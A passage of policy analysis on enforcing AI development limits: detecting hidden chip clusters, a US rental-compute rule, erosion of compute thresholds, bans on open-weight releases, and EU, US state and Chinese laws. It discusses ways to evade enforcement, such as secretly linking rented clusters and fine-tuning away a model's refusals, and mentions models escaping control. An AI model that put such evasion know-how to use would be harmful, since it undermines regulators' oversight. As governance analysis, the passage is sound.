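Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three problems. Inspectors have to prevent misuse of monitored chips, keep new chips from going to unmonitored sites, and find existing hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain manageable even if small clusters become dangerous. In the worst case, inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make the chips. Finding hidden chips gets much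 harder as clusters shrink.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning |

Sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable, mainly by satellite, if nobody is trying to hide them. The figure is based on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in the sample above 10 MW and none below that. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

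Electricity records don't help much in finding small clusters. A steady load of 10 MW could also be a smelter, a university campus or a cryptocurrency mine, and the US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States alone. A load of 0.1 MW looks like one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Searching for dangerous clusters of 10,000 chips might mean visiting a few hundred or a few thousand sites, while searching for clusters of 100 could mean checking the records of millions of businesses. Lowering the limit on cluster size therefore makes enforcement more intrusive long before the limit covers home computers.

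Investigators can also trace chips through records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but has matched only 15% of the total to particular sites. Many of the other chips probably have traceable owners too. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for, enough in principle for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips.

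Some of the missing chips crossed borders illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's computing power. A register that tracks every chip from the factory should allow less smuggling than export controls that mostly rely on the seller, but it couldn't account for the chips that have already disappeared.

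All of this is harder if the owner hides the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Their summary, *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), says that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That holds for a company that isn't hiding its chips, but a government with secret sites might be able to use many more without being detected. *Additional research for Plan A* also reports substantial uncertainty about covert projects.

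A cluster of 10,000 H100s averaging 40% of peak speed can do about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is seven times what it took to train Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 34 times MIRI's limit for new models. Even 1,000 H100s, which a satellite would probably miss, could train Qwen3-235B in under five months. Enforcing MIRI's limits therefore depends on knowing where the chips are rather than on spotting buildings.

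The largest cluster that can escape notice will probably grow, too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.34 a year. If that continues, a 10 MW site will hold about 43,000 H100-equivalents in five years, up from 10,000. The register would also have to become extremely accurate, because the plan slows the growth of computing power rather than stopping it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes an American ceiling of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. At that scale, losing track of two chips in a million would leave 10,000 unaccounted for.

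### A US limit on rented computing power

In November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access to American chips that uses a threshold for clusters. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading existing export controls through data centres in third countries. A Chinese company that can't import the chips could otherwise rent them in Malaysia, for example. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the rule would take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November.

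The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s.

Anyone exporting or transferring the chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain foreign companies access to more than this. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of a group of countries that includes China. The rule also covers access through an intermediary, and it covers chips that are already installed if the data centre later starts renting them to such a company. Data centres that were already renting chips to these companies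 before the rule was published have 90 days to get a licence.

Exporters have to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve this before shipping. This is a kind of surveillance, but of corporate ownership and rented computing capacity. No home computer comes near the threshold, and the rule doesn't require anyone to find out what people run on their own machines.

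The rule leaves large gaps as a limit on AI. American and European companies can train models of any size, and Chinese companies can still use chips they have in China. The rule adds up capacity across data centres that share computing resources or workloads, but a customer might rent 700 H100s from each of several apparently separate providers and secretly connect them. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call splitting computing power like this compute structuring, and they expect better training methods to make it easier. The November rule also abolishes a Biden-era export control on model weights, which was part of a package that BIS had already said it wouldn't enforce.

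### How quickly a threshold erodes

Limits on clusters weaken as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that the computing power needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor r each year. A run that takes 10,000 H100s today will need 10,000 ÷ rᵗ of them after t years, if it lasts equally long. The time until it fits on n chips is therefore:

t = ln(10,000 ÷ n) ÷ ln r

The number of chips has to fall by a factor of 1,250 to reach 8, which fit in one server. The table shows how many years this takes at three values of r, as well as the time to reach some larger clusters.

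| Chips needed | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (hard to see by satellite) | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 758 (the November 2026 rule) | 2.3 years | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 16 (MIRI's limit) | 5.9 years | 3.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 8 (one server) | 6.5 years | 4.0 years | 2.6 years |

These rates are assumptions, and the right one is very uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten name better algorithms as one reason the threshold will have to fall, but don't give a rate. Researchers can estimate r by comparing how much computing power successive models needed to reach the same result. The estimate depends on which test they choose and whether they count gains from better data or from training on a stronger model's answers. Alexander says the price of running AI falls by about 98% per token each year, but this is a poor substitute for that comparison because it reflects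 cheaper chips and competition between sellers as well as better models, and it concerns inference rather than training.

A developer willing to train for longer can start sooner than the table shows. Spreading a three-month run over a year cuts the number of chips needed to a quarter, which shortens the wait by 1.3 years at r = 3. But a server with eight H100s is much faster than a normal home computer. If a good home machine has a quarter of an H100's speed, the compute needed for the run has to fall by another factor of 32, which takes about three more years at r = 3 and a little over one at r = 16. The model also has to fit in the machine's memory, and training needs more memory than inference does.

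The calculation applies to a fixed level of ability, such as that of today's best models. A model that could help cause a catastrophe may at first take more computing power to train, which would leave more time, but that time will eventually run out unless training methods stop improving.

Efficiency gains also make Plan A's estimate about phones and laptops less reassuring. At r = 3, the share of the world's devices needed for a model of today's frontier ability would fall from 5–10% to 0.02–0.04% in five years, or one to two million devices if there are around five billion in total. Those devices would still have to work together over the internet, which is a separate obstacle.

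In ordinary training, the machines combine their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 235 billion parameters at 16 bits each, a full set of corrections is 470 GB. Sending it once would take more than ten hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, compared with two and a half minutes at MIRI's 25 gigabits per second. A training run has many thousands of steps, so home connections are far too slow for ordinary training.

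Newer methods greatly reduce the traffic between sites by letting each one train separately for many steps before combining the results. Kryś and colleagues distinguish between distributed training, which spreads a run across several clusters, and decentralised training, which relies on community volunteers. They warn that both could make runs harder to detect and shut down. Distributed training seems the more immediate problem, since ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would have fast connections and might all go unnoticed by satellites. The largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Alexander, and even that used dedicated AI chips in different places. A secret frontier run on gaming computers is therefore still unlikely.

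Governments could try to slow the fall by restricting research. Under MIRI's draft, training runs above the monitoring limit may use only approved techniques. Plan A instead makes companies publish their algorithms so that no single company or government gets too far ahead, but a secret project could use those algorithms too. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* likes this openness provided that governments can suppress covert projects, but came away more nervous about whether they can.

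A general research ban would require the surveillance that chip rules are supposed to avoid. *AI 2040* describes such a ban in Plan S, its alternative to Plan A, where AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning. The reviewer thinks that slowing progress tenfold in this way would take "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", partly because the line between permitted and forbidden research would be fuzzy. A few people with a whiteboard and a modest computer can develop new training methods. To prevent this, the authorities would have to know what researchers are working on, wherever they do it.

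Even without such a ban, a rule with a fixed compute threshold applies to more companies every year. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first known model above 10²⁶ operations, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. If regulators also lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, the number of regulated developers grows faster. These would be companies and laboratories for some years, but at a high r they could include small firms and universities well before the end of a long pause.

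### Weights that people already have

Rules on chips and clusters limit how models are made, but they do almost nothing to stop people from running weights they have already downloaded. A home computer running a 27-billion-parameter model is far below every threshold in these proposals, no matter how dangerous the model turns out to be.

The thresholds would miss fine-tuning as well. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, so fine-tuning Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active weights, on 10 million tokens of examples would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that many in about an hour, although the model needs several chips to fit in memory. MIRI's monitoring limit is more than 7,000 times higher, so a person could remove a model's refusals this way without coming close to it.

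Inference also complicates the inspection of large data centres. A commenter on *Is a pause enforceable?* noted that some supporters of a pause would stop research but still let people use existing models. Inspectors then couldn't treat a busy cluster as evidence of a violation and would have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. If the cluster serves a chatbot, the permitted work includes customers' private conversations, so how inspectors check the cluster affects customers' privacy even though nobody inspects their own computers.

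Limits on training would still slow the arrival of new local models. But a licensed developer could train a model within the rules and then publish its weights, and the chip register would show no violation. Plan A therefore also bans training new open-weight models.

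## Banning the release of new open-weight models

A release rule covers what a developer may do with a finished model. The developer tests the model and sends the results to a regulator, which decides whether the developer may publish the weights. If the regulator refuses, the developer keeps them on its own servers. The rule would bind a few dozen firms at most, because leading models are so expensive to train. The regulator wouldn't need to know who runs a model or on what machine.

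Tests for an open-weight model have to be stricter than those for a closed one. Built-in safeguards do not survive the release of the weights, so testers need to know what the model can do after someone has trained away its refusals. A regulator can also reverse a mistaken refusal later, but it can't recall the weights after mistakenly allowing their release.

Özcan and colleagues favour "selective openness", which falls between publishing everything and publishing nothing. One version would give a risky model's weights only to vetted researchers. Meta tried this in February 2023 with its first LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Weights shared with enough people to provide most of the benefits of openness may be impossible to keep secret.

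### Plan A's ban after 2030

Scott Alexander suggests in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models after 2030 may have few downsides. The newest open models cost over $100 million to train, and if a leading model costs $10 billion in 2030, companies may no longer want to give it away. He may be right, but in that case the ban would also prevent few releases.

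Instead of allowing open weights, Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms, so that any firm with as much computing power could train a comparable model. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's computing power. Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban without the duty to publish research, and because foreign companies usually comply when the United States tells them to block American users. Publishing algorithms also wouldn't help people who want to run a model privately, because they would still depend on one of the ten companies.

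The start date of Plan A's ban is a bigger problem. In mid-2026 Alexander expected that within six to twelve months open models would match Claude Fable and Mythos, the Anthropic models whose hacking abilities alarmed the US government. If he is right and no other rule intervenes, developers could keep publishing even stronger models for about three years before the ban began.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

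Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a stricter proposal on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The proposal would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as either a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition includes systems that "can easily be modified" to reach that level, so a developer releasing open weights would have to consider what others could turn the model into.

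Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would prohibit acquiring and distributing superintelligent systems as well as developing and deploying them. These bans probably apply to private individuals. The sponsors' summary applies the penalties to "any person or entity", and Tom's Guide reports that they cover "unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly break the law, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Someone who knowingly downloaded a superintelligent model could therefore be penalized even if they didn't work for an AI company.

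The acquisition ban doesn't seem to cover people who download today's home-sized models, but the definition leaves some doubt. A system can meet it without beating every expert, and a strict official might apply it to the best models already on sale. If the models that home computers can run are a few years behind those, the ban could eventually cover files that ordinary people want to run.

The inspection powers apply mainly to developers. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor advanced development, inspect powerful models before release and decide whether to authorise them. It could also order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, and Sanders and Casar want it to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Neither account mentions a power to search private computers. The department wouldn't need one before a model was published,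 because it would know where the model was. If the weights had already spread, it could destroy the copies only by finding the people who held them.

The bill was still in committee in early November. Later that month, The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reported that it was gaining momentum ahead of the new Democratic majority in Congress, although it was uncertain whether moderates would support it. President Trump, who favours rapid AI development, could veto it. The secretary of the new department would set the criteria for advanced AI through an "adaptable and rolling threshold", so Congress could pass the bill without deciding how small a model the permits would eventually cover.

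### Bills that let the government stop a release

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, would by contrast let developers release models without permission, but require them to publish a report with their assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It counts publishing the weights of an existing model as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new risk assessment, so a company that released the weights of a closed model might have to publish a second report.

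Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to help with a weapon, act harmfully without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Information doesn't count if it is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore couldn't use this exception merely because an older open model gives the same answers.

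If the risk were imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. It would also cover modified versions of the model. It apparently would not bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and had no dealings with the developer.

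The bill lets a developer publish its risk report at the same time as the model. If officials then find a danger, they can order the company to switch off a closed model, but people may already have copies of an open one. The bill requires the largest developers to hire independent assessors, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. But Kimi K3 at 4 bits is 1,400 GB, which takes about three hours to download at one gigabit per second. A compulsory waiting period before publication would fix this without involving any users.

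The regulator would learn a lot about developers but very little about anyone else. For example, large private developers would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. The bill counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a hobbyist who slightly altered a very large open model and published the result might arguably qualify as a "frontier developer". Regulators could resolve this uncertainty by counting only the computation that each developer did itself.

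Anthropic's draft bill uses similar thresholds but gives the government less power. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government could stop a release only if there was an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its creator's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for the suspension, and no other agency could order one. Requiring a judge's approval is a useful check on political misuse, but the hearing would have to take place before publication to work against open weights.

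Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating another bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe releases, though companies could challenge those blocks in court. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, was more explicit about open models. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, the bill's definition of "deploy" includes releasing open-source systems, so publishing a covered model would trigger a federal evaluation.

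| Proposal | What happens by default | Who could stop a release | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | No new open weights after 2030 | The United States and China | A recommendation |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No advanced model without a permit | A new federal department | In committee, November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Release with a published report | The Secretary of Commerce | In committee, September 2026 |
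| Anthropic's draft | Release allowed | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Circulating among lawmakers |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Release allowed unless blocked | The federal government | No public text by mid-September 2026 |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee on 23 July. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the end of the congressional term on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Some laws on AI developers are already in force, but these proposals would control publication more tightly.

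### Models below the threshold

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss most models that fit on a home computer. At six operations per active weight for each token, a model with 27 billion parameters, all of them active, would reach it only after this many tokens:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 620 trillion

That is about 17 times as many tokens as Epoch AI's estimate implies for Qwen3-235B, which used only a twentieth of the threshold. A developer could therefore keep publishing models for gaming cards without having to file a report under the FRONTIER Act.

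Small models are also much weaker, so this gap may not matter yet. It could matter more as developers get better at distillation, training one model on another's outputs. The bill counts the computation used to train and later modify a model, but doesn't mention the computation behind a separate model whose outputs it learned from. The bill lets officials raise the threshold in response to advances in efficiency, but not lower it. A rule based on tested abilities would cover a dangerous small model, but many more developers would have to run the tests.

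### Theft and releases from abroad

A company can obey a release ban and still lose its weights to a thief. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to describe how they protect unpublished weights, and developers would have to report a theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. A report would help investigators trace the thief, but if the thief posted the weights, investigators could no more recall them than if the company had published them.

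Plan A would try to make stealing model weights physically difficult. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes guarded data centres that search staff for USB drives and have outside connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. For a 1,400 GB file to take 20 years to copy, the connection could carry only 2.2 kilobytes, or about 550 tokens, a second. Even a model ten times larger would allow only 5,500 tokens a second. A popular chatbot sends out far more, so this protection would suit a model used by a few researchers better than one that serves the public. A public service would have to rely on telling ordinary answers apart from stolen weights.

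Foreign releases are currently a much larger gap in such a ban, because the best open models are Chinese. A ban on American developers alone would hardly delay the strongest downloadable models. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, the Chinese open-weight share rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most OpenRouter customers are not running models at home, but the increase shows how easily users move to foreign models. Alexander thinks that forbidding American companies to host Chinese models would not be very effective, but that a Chinese ban on making them would be.

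American export law generally doesn't cover published technology or software, so it offers little help once weights are public. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a similar exemption in the January 2025 rule on model weights. The rule exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one, even if their training had exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Each strong open release could therefore also free some closed models from control. BIS abolished this control in November 2026.

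The government has more power before a model's weights are published. The June 2026 letter that led Anthropic to take two models offline rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department can place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it can inform a particular person that specific exports need a licence. In principle, it might use a similar letter to stop an American developer from posting weights where foreigners could download them. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

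China may close part of this gap for its own reasons. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Because anyone can download a published model, an export ban would amount to a ban on publication. Even a release restricted to Chinese users would probably leak, because so many people would have copies. Such restrictions would slow new local AI worldwide more than any of the American bills would, without requiring anyone to inspect users' computers. Developers elsewhere could still publish, so the effect would last only until one of them caught up.

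### Do old weights become less dangerous?

A successful release ban would still leave existing weights in circulation. Governments could have copies removed from public download sites, but not from private disks. How much this matters depends on how useful old models remain over time.

In cybersecurity, a model probably becomes less dangerous as it ages, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws it would exploit, provided that people install the updates. In biology, the danger depends more on what the model can help a person do than on how it compares with newer models. If a model can guide someone through making a pathogen today, the same guidance will work in ten years unless suppliers or public health authorities have improved their defences.

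People can get more out of an open-weight model after its release. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompting and connecting a model to other software. Most improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, those increases are equivalent to about 1.5 and 2.7 years of progress. The survey covered older models and selected tests, and the gains may not add up when users combine techniques. Developers now apply many of these techniques before release, which leaves less for others to gain later.

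People could also use closed models to improve old open ones, by collecting a newer model's answers and fine-tuning weights downloaded years earlier on them. Even with a billion tokens of such answers, fine-tuning Qwen3-235B would use nearly a million times less compute than the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Providers can look for customers who collect answers on that scale, but they would have to examine how customers use their services, which is a form of surveillance even though it doesn't involve home computers.

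Better hardware would also make the models already released easier to run at home. Kimi K3 at 4 bits needs eleven times the memory of a 128 GB desktop. If desktop memory doubled every two years, which is faster than it has grown recently, one machine could hold the model after about seven years. People at home would therefore keep getting better AI for some time after a ban, up to roughly the level of the best model released before it plus whatever fine-tuning and tools can add. An old model is unlikely to keep up with the newest ones, but it could still become more dangerous than it was at release, so the date of a ban matters more than its wording.

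### The case against release bans

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended watching for risks beyond those that closed models and other technologies already pose, and being ready to act if they appeared. A year later, Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, opposed export controls on open-weight models.

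By July 2026 the US and Chinese governments were both signalling restrictions. In response, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose a ban, arguing that open models spread the economic benefits of AI, let customers control their own data and prevent a few providers from dominating.

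Opponents of a ban argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Open weights let a small security team test its own software without asking a provider's permission. But publishing a model gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time, while a closed developer can let defenders use it first. If a model is much better at finding flaws than anything already public, that head start could help defenders more than wide access would.

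The signatories are more convincing when they warn about single points of failure. After the June letter, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest models until 1 July, although few of them had anything to do with the government's concern. A company running an open model on its own servers could have kept working. A release ban would expose more of the economy to such decisions, even if the government never monitored anybody.

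The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable when the maker can withdraw the product, but harm from open weights may not be demonstrated until millions of copies exist, so regulators need some way to act on test results. The letter supports evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and it objects to "premature" restrictions, not to all restrictions, so a company could sign it and still accept a power to stop an exceptionally dangerous release.

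Chipmakers, hosting companies and software firms have an interest in free models, and many of them signed. So did OpenAI and Google, which also sell access to closed models. Anthropic is not among the signatories. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open source a "red herring" in competition between AI companies. He said that what matters is whether a model is good, and that somebody still has to host a large one in the cloud. This is a claim about business rather than an argument for a release ban, and it applies less well to the smaller models that people run at home.

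## Enacted AI laws and whom they bind

The bills on releasing models are still pending, but several governments have enacted laws on AI developers and services. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and China's rules for public AI services are in force, although parts of the EU Act apply later. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

None of these laws imposes duties on a private person who downloads an ordinary language model and runs it at home. A new EU ban comes closest, because from 2 December 2026 it covers both supplying and using AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

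### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on "providers", who develop an AI model or system and put it on the market, and some on "deployers", who use a system. An individual can be either. According to Article 3, as reproduced on law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, a person who gives a model away can still be a provider, but a person who uses AI in "a personal non-professional activity" isn't a deployer. Article 2(10) repeats this exclusion, and Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market.

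A person who runs a local model to plan a holiday therefore has no duties under the Act. A freelance translator who runs the same model for clients is a deployer, but most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants.

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model with 27 billion weights passes this threshold after training on about 620 billion tokens, and one with a billion weights passes it after about 17 trillion. The Act therefore covers the makers of many models that are small enough to run on home computers and fall below the American thresholds.

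Article 53 requires these makers to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers of open models are exempt from the documentation duties if their licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model and they don't make money from it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that asking for personal data in exchange for access counts as making money, unless the data is used only for security. A developer who collects downloaders' details for commercial reasons can therefore lose the exemption, which slightly discourages developers from learning who has their model.

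The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A 27-billion-weight model would reach this threshold after training on about 62 trillion tokens, less than twice the number Epoch AI's estimate implies for Qwen3-235B. The strictest EU duties may therefore soon apply to the makers of some models small enough to run at home. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the request doesn't bind people who already have copies.

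Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If nobody outside the company knows the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

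According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, when someone becomes a provider by modifying a model, their documentation duties cover only the modification, but anyone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances.

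This threshold spares small firms and hobbyists, but it is a poor measure of danger. Fine-tuning away a model's refusals can take as little as a millionth of the compute that would make someone a provider, so the Act does not cover one of the modifications that matter most for safety.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained or started training a model above that threshold (reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

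A frontier developer must publish a short report before or when it releases such a model, giving its contact details, the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

Publishing weights triggers the report because releasing a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify. But the state can't block the release. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation and apply only to developers above the revenue limit. A smaller company could therefore break its reporting duty without being fined under this law.

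Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a death after a model escapes control, within 15 days of discovering it. They don't have to find out what their users are doing. A company that runs its own chatbot may notice an incident in its records, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may learn of one only from the news.

New York's version gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has similar deadlines and penalties, and from 2028 it will require yearly independent audits of large developers.

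The disclosure section of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a statement only from large frontier developers, so a home user has nothing to file. One clause might still worry home users because it lets the state fine "any person" $1,000 a day if they develop, deploy or operate "a large frontier model" without a current statement. "Person" includes individuals, and someone who runs a very large model on their own server could be said to operate it. But the clause penalises only people who lack a statement "as required by this section". The legislature could have avoided the doubt by writing "large frontier developer" instead of "person". A version of the Illinois bill that the Illinois General Assembly published before enactment contains almost the same clause.

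### China's rules for public services

China's rules apply to anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China, regardless of computing power, and the official definition of a provider includes individuals. Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated in AGORA, excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The exclusion doesn't mention private individuals, but a person who uses a local model alone isn't offering a service to anyone.

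Providers must keep illegal content out of their services, label generated images and video, and handle complaints. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and must file their algorithms with the authorities. The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment from every service offered to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). Penalties come mostly from other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service.

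The rules bind providers, but they also lead to surveillance of users. A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activities must act against that user, keep the records and report to the authorities. Article 11 forbids collecting unnecessary personal information, but it doesn't remove this duty. The rules therefore give people who distrust the state a reason to prefer local models.

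| Law and main provisions | Threshold | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Private person who downloads and runs a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 2, 3, 51, 53 and 55 | 10²³ operations; 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk | Document the model; manage systemic risk | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Expressly excluded if the use is purely personal |
| California SB 53, §§ 22757.11–22757.15 | More than 10²⁶ operations; more than $500 million revenue for the fuller duties | Publish reports and a safety framework; report incidents | $1 million per violation | No duty |
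| New York RAISE Act, §§ 1420–1428 | Same as California | Same, plus a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million | No duty, despite the "any person" clause |
| Illinois SB 315, sections 5–25 | Same as California | Same as New York, plus yearly audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | No duty |
| China's Interim Measures, Articles 2, 4, 14, 17, 21 and 22 | Offering a service to the public | Control content, label images and video, report illegal use | Set mostly by other laws; suspension of the service | Outside the rules if nobody else gets a service |

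### One hobbyist under all five laws

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an open model with 27 billion weights on 10 million tokens of old letters and diaries to write in a nineteenth-century style. She uses it privately for a few months, then publishes the new weights for free.

The fine-tuning takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If her computer has a quarter of an H100's speed and averages 40% of its peak, it needs four to five hours. If the original developer trained the model on 36 trillion tokens, that training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

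**In the EU**, the personal-use exclusion covers her while she uses the model alone. Publishing it doesn't make her the provider of a general-purpose model, because she has used far less than a third of the original compute. Her computer would need about 600 years to reach that threshold, and more than ten years to reach even the lowest substitute threshold.

If she turned the model into a finished app, she might become the provider of an AI system. Article 50(2) would then require her to mark the text the app generates as artificial. Under the Act, supplying something on the market means supplying it as part of a commercial activity, even for free, so a hobby project may be exempt.

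**In California and New York**, she would count as a frontier developer only if she had used more than 10²⁶ operations herself, which would take her computer about 32,000 years. She can therefore use and publish the model without filing a report.

**In Illinois**, she is also exempt because the model she started from is well below the threshold. Her exemption would be less certain if she fine-tuned a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts both the original training and later fine-tuning toward a frontier model's total and, unlike California's law, doesn't explicitly require that the person has used that much computing power herself. She might then have to provide a short transparency report, but the law's main penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

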